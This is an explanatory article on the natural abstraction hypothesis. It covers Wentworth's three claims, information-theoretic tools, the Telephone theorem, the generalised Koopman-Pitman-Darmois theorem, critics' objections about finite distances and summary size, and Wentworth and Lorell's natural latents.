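# The natural abstraction hypothesis and partial abstractions of complex systems

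## What the natural abstraction hypothesis claims

The natural abstraction hypothesis claims that an observer needs to know only a few facts about a complicated system to predict its effects elsewhere, and that very different observers will settle on the same few facts. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend), gave the hypothesis its standard form in 2021.

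An enormous number of things could conceivably affect the speed of a sled on a hill, including the angle of the slope, the weight and material of the sled, the wetness of the snow, and the phase of the moon. Yet a person who holds perhaps a dozen of them fixed will get a consistent speed and can ignore the billions of others. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) treats the sled as typical and regards the search for the few variables that matter as in some sense the central project of science. Wentworth also remarks in a set of slides that a few variables must be enough fairly often, or science could not work the way it does.

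An abstraction, or summary, is a description that keeps some information about a system and discards the rest. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a longer introduction to the subject, gives the example of a road map, which omits nearly everything about the ground but still lets a driver find the fastest route.

### Three claims

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three parts:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information that is relevant "far away" from it.
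- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of minds, built in different ways, learn and use approximately the same summaries.

"Far away" usually means distant in space or time, though Wentworth allows other senses. A resistor in an electronic circuit contains a vast number of moving molecules, but an engineer working on another part of the circuit needs only the rule V = IR, which relates the voltage across the resistor to the current through it. Noise in everything between the resistor and that part of the circuit wipes out the remaining information about the molecules' motion.

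The first two claims, abstractability and human-compatibility, are empirical. Distant predictions could have required every detail, and only observation can show that they don't in our world. Wentworth treats convergence as more mathematical. He hopes for theorems about which learning systems acquire which abstractions in which environments, and expects to need experiments to find out which theorems to look for. He proposed a kind of experiment for each claim. To test abstractability, researchers would simulate a realistic system in fine detail and count how many numbers matter at a distance. To test human-compatibility, they would check whether a person recognises those numbers as familiar concepts. To test convergence, they would train a predictor in a simulated world whose abstractions they already know, and look for those abstractions inside the predictor.

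In substance, each claim could hold while the others fail, although Wentworth's wording of the last two refers back to the summaries in the first. In an early calculation, he took a randomly wired network of variables with Gaussian noise and picked out distant regions of 110 variables each. He found that between 3 and 10 numbers, depending on how one counts, captured the relation between two regions. This supports abstractability, at least for this toy system, but has no bearing on human-compatibility, because nobody has everyday concepts for the parts of a random network. Convergence could hold without human-compatibility if a family of AI systems agreed on concepts that no human uses. It could also hold without abstractability if the systems shared a large and clumsy set of concepts merely because they learned from the same data.

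*Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review of Wentworth's research by three other researchers, breaks the claim that minds converge on "approximately the same summaries" into smaller claims. One is that most minds draw on a common pool of abstractions, each using some subset of it. Another is that the pool is roughly discrete, with gaps between its members. For example, one observer of a turning gear might track its rotational velocity ω and its temperature T, while another tracks only the product ω<sup>α</sup>·T<sup>β</sup> for some arbitrary powers α and β. Varying the powers smoothly gives a continuous family of summaries. If minds chose freely from that family, two of them could hold concepts that were close but never quite the same. The discreteness claim is that minds use velocity and temperature rather than these mixtures.

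Some readers of the 2021 post doubted that even humans converge on the same abstractions. One of them pointed to traditional Pacific navigators, who steer between two islands by imagining a third and tracking its position relative to the stars. Western anthropologists had great difficulty working out what the third island was for, and the navigators had as much trouble with Western charts. Wentworth's general answer to such doubts is that a mind's values and needs influence which of the available abstractions it learns, but not which ones are available. Two minds could then use only natural abstractions and still have few in common. It therefore matters that, according to the 2023 review, a general-purpose mind can learn any natural abstraction once it becomes relevant. For example, a person who has never seen snow lacks the concept but can learn it from very few examples.

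### Same predictions, different concepts

The convergence claim is about what goes on inside a mind. A reader asked Wentworth whether one could test it by checking that different systems make the same predictions and recommendations. He replied that this might also be true but was a different claim, since systems can behave identically while using very different internal structures.

Two models can make exactly the same checkable predictions but work in radically different ways internally. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised this problem, called indeterminacy. The mathematical paper *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from it.

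Suppose two people look out of a basement window on 200 mornings. They can see whether the pavement is wet and whether a neighbour is carrying an umbrella, but they can't see the sky. The pavement is wet and the neighbour has an umbrella on 82 mornings, and the pavement is dry and the neighbour has no umbrella on another 82. On 18 mornings the pavement is wet but there is no umbrella, and on the other 18 it is dry but there is one. The first observer explains the pattern by rain, which wets the pavement and makes the neighbour take an umbrella. The second has no concept of rain and believes that the neighbour checks the pavement, then takes an umbrella 82 percent of the time if it is wet and 18 percent of the time if it is dry. Both observers make identical forecasts about pavements and umbrellas, so more mornings at the window will not favour either explanation.

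The pavement and the umbrella are observables, variables that an observer can measure and predict. Rain is a latent, an unmeasured variable in the first observer's model that explains how the observables are related. Pouring water on the pavement would settle this dispute, because only the second observer expects that to make the umbrella appear. Quine's problem is harder because it concerns models that agree on everything anyone could check.

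In practice, people seem to avoid the problem much of the time. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which they couldn't do if they had to choose among all the meanings logically compatible with those examples. Most of the narrowing down must happen before the baby hears the word. Wentworth and Lorell also cite trained neural networks, where the evidence is disputed. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes studies in which more powerful models resembled one another more closely, while *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* reports that researchers at the Swiss university EPFL found a more complex picture.

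The question matters a good deal to interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a neural network is computing from its internal activity. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about arrangements of particles as such. An engineer who wants an AI system to protect trees must therefore find whatever inside the network corresponds to trees, and be confident that it corresponds to nothing else. There is something definite to find if human and machine concepts match, but if they don't, a network might predict forests perfectly well using internal quantities that no human language has a word for. *Natural Abstractions* suggests that in that case it may make sense to put more effort into getting AI systems to use human concepts in the first place.

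### Measuring what one thing reveals about another

Most of the theory uses a few ideas from information theory and probability, and the 200 mornings will do to introduce them.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p. The neighbour carries an umbrella on 100 of the 200 mornings, so the entropy of the umbrella is 1 bit. If the neighbour carried it on only one morning in ten, the entropy would be about 0.47 bits, because the guess "no umbrella" would usually be right.

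Mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing one variable gives us about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains once Y is known. Seeing the pavement changes the probabilities for the umbrella from an even split to an 82-to-18 split, which lowers the entropy from 1 bit to about 0.68 bits. The pavement therefore carries about 0.32 bits of information about the umbrella.

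Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning one doesn't help us predict the other. Suppose it rained on 100 of the mornings. On those mornings the pavement was wet 90 times, the umbrella was out 90 times, and both happened 81 times, which matches 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. On the 100 rainless mornings the counts were 10, 10 and 1, which matches 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. So once we know whether it rained, seeing the pavement doesn't help us predict the umbrella, and the 0.32 bits of mutual information between them fall to zero. In symbols, P(pavement, umbrella | rain) = P(pavement | rain) × P(umbrella | rain). Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation, and it is half of their definition of a natural latent, a kind of summary that they prove can be translated between observers.

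Mutual information does not reflect how much work it takes to extract the bits, and this limitation matters for translation. *Natural Abstractions* gives the example of a function that is easy to compute but, for cryptographic reasons, infeasible to reverse, even though its output contains all the information about its input. Two minds could share information in this sense without either being able to read the other's concepts. Wentworth agreed that his results until then had left out how minds represent their abstractions.

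Conditional independence can also define a boundary. A Markov blanket around part of a system is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of that part independent of everything outside it. The voltage and current at the two ends of a resistor nearly form such a blanket, because someone who knows them would learn almost nothing more about the rest of the circuit by examining the molecules inside. Blankets can be nested, and Wentworth's Telephone theorem concerns the information that survives through an infinite sequence of nested blankets.

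Coarse-graining means lumping many detailed states into fewer groups, as when someone records every rain gauge reading above one millimetre as "rain". Formally, it is a function F that turns the full state X into a summary F(X). The definition doesn't require the summary to be useful. Sorting mornings by whether an odd or even number of raindrops fell is also a coarse-graining, but it would presumably be useless for predicting whether people carry umbrellas. For the hypothesis to hold, some summaries must be much better than others, and better for many observers at once.

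### What "natural" means

People who debate the hypothesis sometimes use "natural" in different senses. Some call an abstraction natural if a wide variety of agents would find it useful. Others call it natural only if an agent cannot complete certain tasks without it. Wentworth uses the word for abstractions on which distributed systems produced by local selection pressures should converge. Such a system has many parts and develops through small changes, of which the ones that work survive. Evolved brains and neural networks trained step by step both seem to fit this description. Wentworth's requirement is stronger than usefulness, because a process of small steps cannot reach every useful structure, but weaker than necessity, because there may be other routes to the same result.

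Wentworth gave this definition in reply to an objection from Charlie Steiner, one of the critics whose views appear in *Natural Abstractions*. Steiner argued that neither humans nor neural networks learn all the abstractions that would be useful to them. Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors. Once the network has one way of solving a problem, learning a second way would not reduce errors further, so training hardly pushes the network towards it. Machine-learning researchers call this gradient starvation. Where the effect is strong, the abstractions a network learns depend heavily on its starting point. Steiner granted that training would push networks to learn any indispensable abstractions, but he suspected that these are basic ones like "discrete object", and that "human values" is far from being one of them.

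The reply seems to answer only part of the objection. Wentworth builds local selection into the definition, so he no longer has to claim that minds will find every useful abstraction, including those that small steps cannot reach. But this does not address dependence on the starting point. If two runs of the same local process can settle on different solutions, then convergence under local selection is in doubt, and only experiments on actual learning systems can show how often that happens.

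*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) takes a more modest position. It compares shared concepts to the similar bodies of sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs, whose ancestors were very different. On this view, minds converge when they face similar pressures in similar environments. This convergence can be real and useful but still break down when the architecture or training method changes. Naturalness might also be a matter of degree. In *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, a concept is more natural when learning algorithms that can efficiently learn our universe have a stronger built-in bias towards it.

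None of these meanings is quite the same as that of a natural kind in philosophy, which is a category that reflects real structure in the world rather than human convention. Philosophers dispute whether artefacts such as cars can be natural kinds, but under Wentworth's hypothesis a car is probably as natural an abstraction as a tree.

### Partial abstractions

Hardly any summary of a real system is perfect, and researchers often call the failures leaks. Here, "partial abstraction" means a summary that falls short in information, mechanism or range of validity, though the term has no settled technical meaning.

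A summary is incomplete in information if it accounts for only some of the dependence between observables. Somebody who knew the season, but not whether it had rained, could explain only part of the 0.32 bits shared by pavement and umbrella. The similar-sounding partial information decomposition is a tool from information theory that divides the information two sources provide about a target into what both carry, what only one carries, and what is available only from the two together. There, "partial" refers to the pieces of the information and does not imply an incomplete summary.

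An abstraction can also be incomplete in its mechanism. The observer who thought that the neighbour was checking the pavement had all 0.32 bits and was right that the neighbour responds to something, but had the wrong cause. The observer's predictions were perfect until somebody poured a bucket of water on the pavement.

A summary can also be accurate in both respects only within certain limits. V = IR with a fixed resistance describes an ordinary resistor well at moderate currents. At a high enough current, the resistor heats up, its resistance changes, and it eventually burns out. The molecular details that the engineer had been ignoring then affect the rest of the circuit.

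## A gas in a box: which information survives distance and time

A sealed, insulated box of gas is probably the clearest example of a complicated system with a small summary. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> molecules. If one physicist measures every molecule's position and velocity to twenty decimal places, and another measures only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box, then an hour later the first can predict no more about the gas than the second.

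Collisions destroy the first physicist's advantage. A molecule of air typically travels more than a hundred times its own width before it hits another, so a tiny error in its direction noticeably changes the angle at which it hits the next one. Each collision multiplies the error by roughly a hundred or more. After ten collisions, which take about two billionths of a second, an error of one part in 10<sup>20</sup> has grown so large that the molecule's direction is completely unknown. But the total energy stays the same because a collision only moves energy from one molecule to another, the number of molecules because nothing can get in or out, and the volume because the walls are rigid.

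Which quantities survive depends on what the box contains and whether it reacts. If a spark ignites a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen, the number of molecules changes, but the numbers of hydrogen and oxygen atoms do not. Different sets of quantities can also hold the same information. Someone who knows the temperature, pressure and volume can use the gas laws to calculate the energy and the number of molecules, and vice versa.

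Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed Wentworth's work critically in 2023, but he shares the hope behind it and uses a gas to explain why. He imagines predicting the velocity of one molecule after a long time. Someone with exact knowledge of the starting state and enough computing power could calculate it. Anyone with substantially less, human or superintelligence, can do no better than the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which gives each velocity a probability proportional to exp(−e/kT), where e is the molecule's energy at that velocity, T is the temperature and k is a constant. The temperature depends only on the average energy per molecule. An observer who knows that average can't improve the prediction without simulating the whole box exactly, so every observer between those two extremes, however intelligent, has to use energy or something equivalent. Soares's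 "wild hope" is that concepts like "tree" and "window" are a little like this too.

### The Telephone theorem

In the game of Telephone, players pass a message down a line by whispering it from one person to the next. By the end the words are usually scrambled, though the length of the message may survive. *The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) treats the whole physical world as a game like this.

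Physical influences are local, so anything that affects a distant place must first affect the places in between. Heat from a toaster reaches a thermometer across the room through successive shells of air. Each shell is a Markov blanket between the toaster and everything further out. The toaster is message M<sub>0</sub>, and the shells are messages M<sub>1</sub>, M<sub>2</sub> and so on. For a gas in a box, the messages are snapshots of all the molecules at successive moments, so time takes the place of distance.

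The theorem concerns how much M<sub>n</sub> still reveals about M<sub>0</sub> when n is large. The proof has four steps:

1. Information about the original message never increases. M<sub>n+1</sub> depends on M<sub>0</sub> only through M<sub>n</sub>, so I(M<sub>0</sub>;M<sub>n+1</sub>) ≤ I(M<sub>0</sub>;M<sub>n</sub>). Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. The loss at each step is exactly I(M<sub>0</sub>;M<sub>n</sub>|M<sub>n+1</sub>), the number of bits that M<sub>n</sub> would add about the original for somebody who already knew M<sub>n+1</sub>.
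2. Mutual information cannot fall below zero. If it is finite at the start, never rises and has a floor, it must approach some limit. The losses must therefore shrink towards zero.
3. Suppose the loss at some step is exactly zero. Then M<sub>n</sub> adds nothing about the original once we know M<sub>n+1</sub>, and M<sub>n+1</sub> adds nothing once we know M<sub>n</sub>. Any two successive messages that can occur together must therefore give the same probabilities for the original: P(M<sub>0</sub>|M<sub>n</sub>) = P(M<sub>0</sub>|M<sub>n+1</sub>).
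4. Write f(M<sub>n</sub>) for the whole distribution P(M<sub>0</sub>|M<sub>n</sub>), and g(M<sub>n+1</sub>) for P(M<sub>0</sub>|M<sub>n+1</sub>). Step 3 then becomes f(M<sub>n</sub>) = g(M<sub>n+1</sub>), with probability 1.

The last equation is a deterministic constraint: a quantity computed from one message always equals a quantity computed from the next. That quantity, f(M<sub>n</sub>), contains all the information M<sub>n</sub> has about the original, because it is the best possible forecast of M<sub>0</sub> from M<sub>n</sub>. Conversely, if some quantity is always the same for two successive messages and contains all the information either has about the original, then no information about the original is lost between them.

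In a real chain the losses usually approach zero but never reach it, so the constraint is exact only in the limit. *Natural Abstractions*, by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, gives a rigorous version, proving that the forecasts f(M<sub>n</sub>) converge in probability. This means the chance that a forecast differs from the limiting one by more than any fixed amount approaches zero along the chain. There is an exception that matters for genes: information copied many times over can survive even if no single copy is exact.

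### A bit that fades and a fact that doesn't

Suppose the message is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each player has a 1 percent chance of flipping it. The correlation between the first bit and a later one is the probability that they match minus the probability that they differ. After one step it is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Each further step multiplies it by 0.98, so after n steps it is 0.98<sup>n</sup>. The two bits then match with probability (1 + 0.98<sup>n</sup>)/2, and their mutual information is 1 bit minus the entropy of whether they match.

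| Steps | Correlation | Chance that the bit is right | Information left (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 99% | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 91% | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 57% | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 0.000000002 | 50% | 2 × 10<sup>−18</sup> |

A lower error rate would delay the decline, but any fixed rate above zero leads to the same end.

Now let each player pass on two bits and, 1 percent of the time, flip both together. Each bit on its own fades as before. But flipping both bits never changes whether they match, so that fact survives any number of steps. Of the 2 bits in the original message, about 1.013 remain after 100 steps. One whole bit records whether the pair matches, and the other 0.013 bits are what is left of everything else. Energy is like whether the pair matches, in that we have to calculate it from all the molecules together.

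### What Wentworth simulated

A few months before the theorem, Wentworth ran a calculation that compared distant regions of about 110 variables. He scattered 50,000 variables over a plane, linked neighbouring ones in a mesh of triangles, and made each variable a weighted sum of those feeding into it plus independent Gaussian noise. He counted regions as distant if they were many links apart in the mesh. The test failed mainly when two regions overlapped or lay very close together.

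For each pair of regions, Wentworth calculated how every variable in one varied with every variable in the other. Singular value decomposition splits the resulting table into separate patterns. Each pattern pairs a weighted sum over the first region with a weighted sum over the second, and its singular value measures how much the two sums vary together. The number of singular values above zero is the number of quantities an observer needs from one region to predict the other as well as possible.

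For the first pair of regions, the largest singular values were about 599,000, 122, 0.19, 0.001 and 0.0002. Wentworth thought that everything from the fourth value down was probably rounding error, which would leave three real quantities, and he put the maximum at seven. The important result is that so few values were distinguishable from zero. How steeply the values fall is not a measure of information, because a singular value also grows with the size of the fluctuations.

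He also took one region and compared its best summary for predicting one distant region with its best summary for predicting another. The two most important quantities were almost identical in both summaries, with correlations of about 0.996. This is a small piece of evidence for convergence, since observers in two different places would want nearly the same facts. When Wentworth enlarged a region, the number of variables along its edge grew but the summary stayed about the same size, so it was not simply a list of what was happening at the boundary.

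The result depends on the layout. When Wentworth wired the variables together at random, so that any two were only a few links apart, he needed 10 or 12 quantities, and the summaries for different distant regions matched less reliably. He defended the flat mesh as more like physical space. He had also tuned the strength of the links to what he considered the hardest case. With weaker links, noise would have wiped out all the information, and with stronger ones all the variables would have moved together, so the summary would have been trivially small either way.

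*Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a set of Wentworth's slides, illustrates the same idea with billiards and electronics, but its singular values come from the random network. Nobody had shown by simulation that the method could recover energy from colliding balls. A network of weighted sums lacks the chaos that erases the details of a gas.

Wentworth had hoped to bridge this gap by treating a chaotic system as a patchwork of small, roughly linear regions. In his September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he reported that the plan "ran straight into a brick wall". The path of a chaotic system leaves any small region, takes a long excursion and returns very close to where it started. What happens on the excursion determines which information survives, and an approximation valid only inside the region misses it. One reader, David Reber, thought Wentworth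 was wrong to insist on chaos, since the Telephone theorem doesn't require it and many useful systems aren't chaotic. He suggested trying linear systems with feedback first. Wentworth later tried the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, and he said that basically didn't work either.

The failure explains much of Wentworth's enthusiasm for the theorem. Directly calculating what one part of a system reveals about a distant part requires adding up the effects of every possible combination of noise in between, which is infeasible for large systems in general. Finding a deterministic constraint requires solving equations, which can also be difficult, but Wentworth expected it to be much more manageable.

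### The generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem

Even with a small summary, an observer must store the probabilities that go with it. Wentworth's example is a wooden chair. If each small patch of wood can be in 10 states, a complete table of probabilities for 100 patches has 10<sup>100</sup> entries. Human brains don't store such tables, so he looked for a more compact form.

He found a candidate in classical statistics. Someone who wants to estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution from a million measurements can calculate the mean and variance of the sample and then throw the measurements away. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem says that, for independent measurements and under some technical conditions, a sufficient statistic of fixed size exists only if the distribution belongs to the exponential family:

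P(x|θ) = h(x) · exp(f(θ)·g(x)) / Z(θ)

Here θ is the unknown quantity, g(x) lists the features of the data that go into the summary, h(x) is a weight that doesn't depend on θ, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution has this form, where g is the energy and f is −1/kT.

Wentworth generalised the theorem to variables that influence one another, so long as each one interacts directly with only a few others. Most of the variables must still follow the exponential form. If the summary contains D numbers and each variable has at most k others in its Markov blanket, there are fewer than k<sup>2</sup>D exceptions. With D = 3 and k = 6, there are fewer than 108 exceptions, a negligible share of a system with millions of variables.

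The Telephone theorem was supposed to identify the features, such as energy, and the generalised theorem was supposed to supply the formula that uses them. Wentworth thought he had proved a link along these lines, but the proof turned out to be wrong. He told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he thought there was an 80 percent chance that the whole statement was false.

Soares also pointed out that even if two regions share only a small amount of information, an observer may not be able to summarise measurements of one region in a few numbers that capture what they reveal about the other. The generalised theorem assumes that such numbers exist. They do in the gas, because a few molecules hitting a thermometer are enough to estimate the temperature of the whole box. Soares wanted to know why this happens so often elsewhere, and thought that assuming it came close to assuming the conclusion. Wentworth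 agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems" and said he had kept confusing a small amount of shared information with a small summary.

### How much the Telephone theorem proves

Leon Lang wrote in a comment on *The Telephone Theorem* that its mathematics seemed "pretty tautological" to him, though he still found it interesting. He reads the theorem as making two claims. The first is that to predict M<sub>0</sub> from M<sub>n</sub>, it is enough to keep the probabilities that M<sub>n</sub> gives for M<sub>0</sub>, which is true by definition. The second is that those probabilities eventually settle down, because a finite amount of information cannot keep shrinking by sizeable amounts forever.

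For the gas, this objection is largely right. The function f in the proof is a list of probabilities, one for every possible starting state of every molecule. The theorem shows that the list converges, but it doesn't mention energy, and we can fill in "energy" only because physicists already knew that energy is conserved. Lang had no idea how to find the corresponding quantity in an unfamiliar system. In a comment on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Adam Shai pointed Wentworth to earlier work on a related problem by the physicist Jim Crutchfield, who had developed a procedure for grouping together the histories of a system that constrain its future in the same way.

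Lang also objects to the direction of prediction. The theorem is always about predicting M<sub>0</sub> from evidence further and further away, but we usually need an abstraction to predict a nearby object's effects on many distant ones. Mutual information is symmetrical, so M<sub>0</sub> and M<sub>n</sub> contain the same number of bits about each other, but a summary of M<sub>n</sub> is not a summary of M<sub>0</sub>.

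Part of this gap can be closed. If two starting states of the toaster lead to the same probabilities for one shell of air, they lead to the same probabilities for every shell beyond it. A summary of the toaster that is good enough for one shell is therefore good enough for all the later ones. But this covers only a single chain of shells. Someone weighing the toaster from below needs a different fact about it than someone holding a thermometer near it, and the theorem does not guarantee that a short list of facts will be enough for everyone.

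Chan, Lang and Jenner also point out in *Natural Abstractions* that the Telephone theorem puts no limit on the size of summaries, while the abstractability claim is that they are small. The theorem holds even when every message in a chain is a perfect copy of the one before, in which case the "summary" is the entire message. Wentworth had called the claim "basically proven", while noting that he hadn't yet dealt with the dimension of the summary. The reviewers replied that the dimension was exactly what needed proving. Wentworth conceded that he had been overexcited. He had relied on intuitions from physics, where conserved quantities are usually few, and he accepted that the same might not be true in general.

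The definitions also depend on how we divide a system into variables. Suppose two particles are either both on the left of a line or both on the right. If we describe them by their two positions, we can infer from either position which side the other particle is on. If we instead describe the same particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, the redundancy disappears, because in the reviewers' example knowing one of these numbers gives us no information about the other. Wentworth answered that physics supplies a preferred division, because things interact with what is near them, and that an observer has no reason to mix together the states of five distant places. One reviewer was not convinced, because physicists often describe large groups of particles by their centre of mass.

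None of the theorems showed that different minds learn the same abstractions, or that abstractions come in separate units with gaps between them. Chan, Lang and Jenner therefore advised readers to judge the hypothesis mainly on examples and experiments. They worried that Wentworth had published no major experiments almost two years after announcing the project. He replied that he ran experiments when they would help him find the right answer, and was not trying to build an impressive case for others. That is a reasonable way to do early research, but it gives outsiders little evidence for judging the hypothesis. Jenner later stood by the critique, and still thought Wentworth's writing had been far more optimistic than the results justified.

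### Finite distances

The most serious objection is that the theorem describes an infinite limit, while people use abstractions at moderate distances. *Natural Abstractions* gives the example of a turning gear. The gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away but makes no predictable difference in another galaxy. If we counted only the information that survives forever, the gear's speed would be as irrelevant as the motion of a single atom.

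The same applies to the gas. No real box is perfectly insulated, so the gas slowly loses energy and eventually reaches room temperature, whatever its temperature was before. Energy is an excellent summary over times much longer than a few collisions take and much shorter than the box takes to cool. It is therefore a partial abstraction with a limited range of validity.

A change to the noisy bit shows how misleading the limit can be. Suppose the players get more careful, so the chance of a flip at step n is 1 percent divided by n. All the information still disappears in the limit, as it does with a fixed 1 percent chance, but about 0.46 bits remain after a million steps. If the chance falls faster, as 1 percent divided by n<sup>2</sup>, about 0.88 bits remain even in the limit. Both channels are useful to anyone living within the first million steps, although only the second counts as preserving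 information under the theorem.

The size of a summary can also change with distance. *A quick-and-dirty test for relatively-low-dimensional interaction in an example system* considers two clusters of about 1,000 particles each. If the clusters are far apart, an observer should be able to treat one as a single point, described by the three coordinates of its centre of mass. If they are a little closer, the observer would also need to know roughly how lopsided that cluster is. If they overlap, there may be no small summary. An account of everyday abstractions has to cover the intermediate distances.

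Soares made the objection most sharply, mainly against a later theorem of Wentworth's about redundant information. Wentworth proposed finding a system's redundant information by repeatedly picking one variable, forgetting its value and drawing a new one at random, conditional on all the others. Any information that survives endless repetition must have been recoverable from elsewhere in the system. For example, we could guess a good deal about a forgotten window's height and tint from the other windows. Soares found that the theorem applied only to infinitely many variables, and he constructed a case in which the finite answers did not approach the infinite one. Since there are only finitely many windows, he couldn't see how the theorem applied to them. The theorem worked at infinity but broke down for finite systems, which is the reverse of many equations physicists use.

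Soares later made the same complaint about the Telephone theorem, where it is somewhat overstated. The losses along any chain, even a finite one, can't add up to more than the information at the start. If the original message contains 1 bit, at most 100 steps can lose 0.01 bits or more, and at every other step the information is nearly conserved. The result is still weak, because many very small losses can add up to a total loss, and it doesn't give the distance at which a useful summary will appear.

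Wentworth accepted the main point from all these critics. He said he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite systems, and had avoided more formal proofs partly because he didn't yet know the right way to handle approximation. After building on the Telephone theorem for about a year and a half, he proposed a new foundation in *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023). Wentworth and Lorell's later results allow for approximation. These results start from two observers with different models of the same data and don't need an infinite chain of messages.

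## Two observers and a biased coin: when their summaries must agree

Alice and Bob are watching somebody flip a bent coin. They agree on the probability of every possible sequence of heads and tails. Alice explains the flips using the coin's bias, the long-run share of flips that land heads. Bob explains them using some other concept, which Alice can't see. She wants to be sure that, whatever Bob's concept is, anyone who knew its value could work out the value of hers.

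Wentworth and Lorell found the exact conditions under which Alice can be sure. They make three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observables, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>. In symbols, P[X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> | M<sup>A</sup>] = P[X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> | M<sup>B</sup>], where M<sup>A</sup> and M<sup>B</sup> are their models. They may disagree about everything else.
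- They divide the data into those observables in the same way. For the coin, X<sub>1</sub> could be the first 1,000 flips and X<sub>2</sub> the next 1,000.
- Each observer's latent accounts for the whole connection between X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>.

### Mediation and redundancy

The third assumption, mediation, is that X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are independent once we know the latent Λ, as the pavement and the umbrella were once we knew whether it had rained. The coin's bias mediates perfectly, because someone who knows that the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time learns nothing about the second batch of flips by looking at the first.

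To measure how far a latent falls short of mediation, Wentworth and Lorell use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D<sub>KL</sub>(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q). It is zero when the distributions P and Q are the same. Otherwise it is the average number of bits that somebody wastes by designing a code for Q when the data really follow P. The mediation error compares the true distribution with the one that would hold if Λ mediated perfectly:

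ε<sub>med</sub> = D<sub>KL</sub>(P[X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub>, Λ] ‖ P[Λ] P[X<sub>1</sub>|Λ] P[X<sub>2</sub>|Λ])

This works out to I(X<sub>1</sub>;X<sub>2</sub>|Λ), the number of bits that the observables still share once we know the latent.

Redundancy means that we can work out the latent from X<sub>1</sub> alone, and also from X<sub>2</sub> alone. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a photograph of a bicycle is cut into small patches, and any one patch is enough to tell the bicycle's colour. The redundancy errors are the conditional entropies H(Λ|X<sub>1</sub>) and H(Λ|X<sub>2</sub>), the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing one observable.

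A natural latent satisfies both conditions, though either is easy to satisfy alone. A complete record of all 2,000 flips mediates perfectly, because it leaves nothing to learn about the flips, but nobody could reconstruct it from one batch. A latent that always has the same value is perfectly redundant but carries no information about the flips.

### Why a mediator determines a redundant latent

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that if one latent, Λ, mediates between X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, and another, Λ′, is redundant across them, then anyone who knows Λ can work out Λ′. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a post from 2024, compares the mediator to a pipe that carries everything X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> have in common, so any fact found at both ends must have gone through it.

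A proof that keeps track of the errors takes only a few lines. Write ε<sub>1</sub> for H(Λ′|X<sub>1</sub>) and ε<sub>2</sub> for H(Λ′|X<sub>2</sub>).

1. Suppose we know Λ but not Λ′. Looking at X<sub>1</sub> would remove some of our uncertainty about Λ′ and leave the rest: H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X<sub>1</sub>|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X<sub>1</sub>).
2. The part it would leave is at most ε<sub>1</sub>, because X<sub>1</sub> alone gives us Λ′ to within ε<sub>1</sub> bits, and knowing Λ as well can't increase our uncertainty on average.
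3. The part it would remove is at most I(Λ′,X<sub>2</sub>;X<sub>1</sub>|Λ), since Λ′ and X<sub>2</sub> together share at least as much with X<sub>1</sub> as Λ′ does alone. That quantity equals I(X<sub>1</sub>;X<sub>2</sub>|Λ) + I(Λ′;X<sub>1</sub>|Λ,X<sub>2</sub>). The first term is ε<sub>med</sub>. The other is at most ε<sub>2</sub>, because somebody who has seen X<sub>2</sub> has at most ε<sub>2</sub> bits left to learn about Λ′.
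4. Adding these together, H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε<sub>med</sub> + ε<sub>1</sub> + ε<sub>2</sub>.

If all three errors are zero, Λ determines Λ′ completely. If they are small, Λ leaves only a little doubt.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the same thing with diagrams. They start with a diagram in which Λ mediates between X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>. They attach one copy of Λ′ to X<sub>1</sub>, which adds an error of ε<sub>1</sub>, and another to X<sub>2</sub>, which adds ε<sub>2</sub>. Then they erase X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, leaving a diagram in which Λ mediates between the two copies of Λ′. The copies can be independent given Λ only if Λ leaves no uncertainty about Λ′, so Λ must determine Λ′.

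### Two batches of 1,000 flips

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, and writes down the median, so the median shows which side came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

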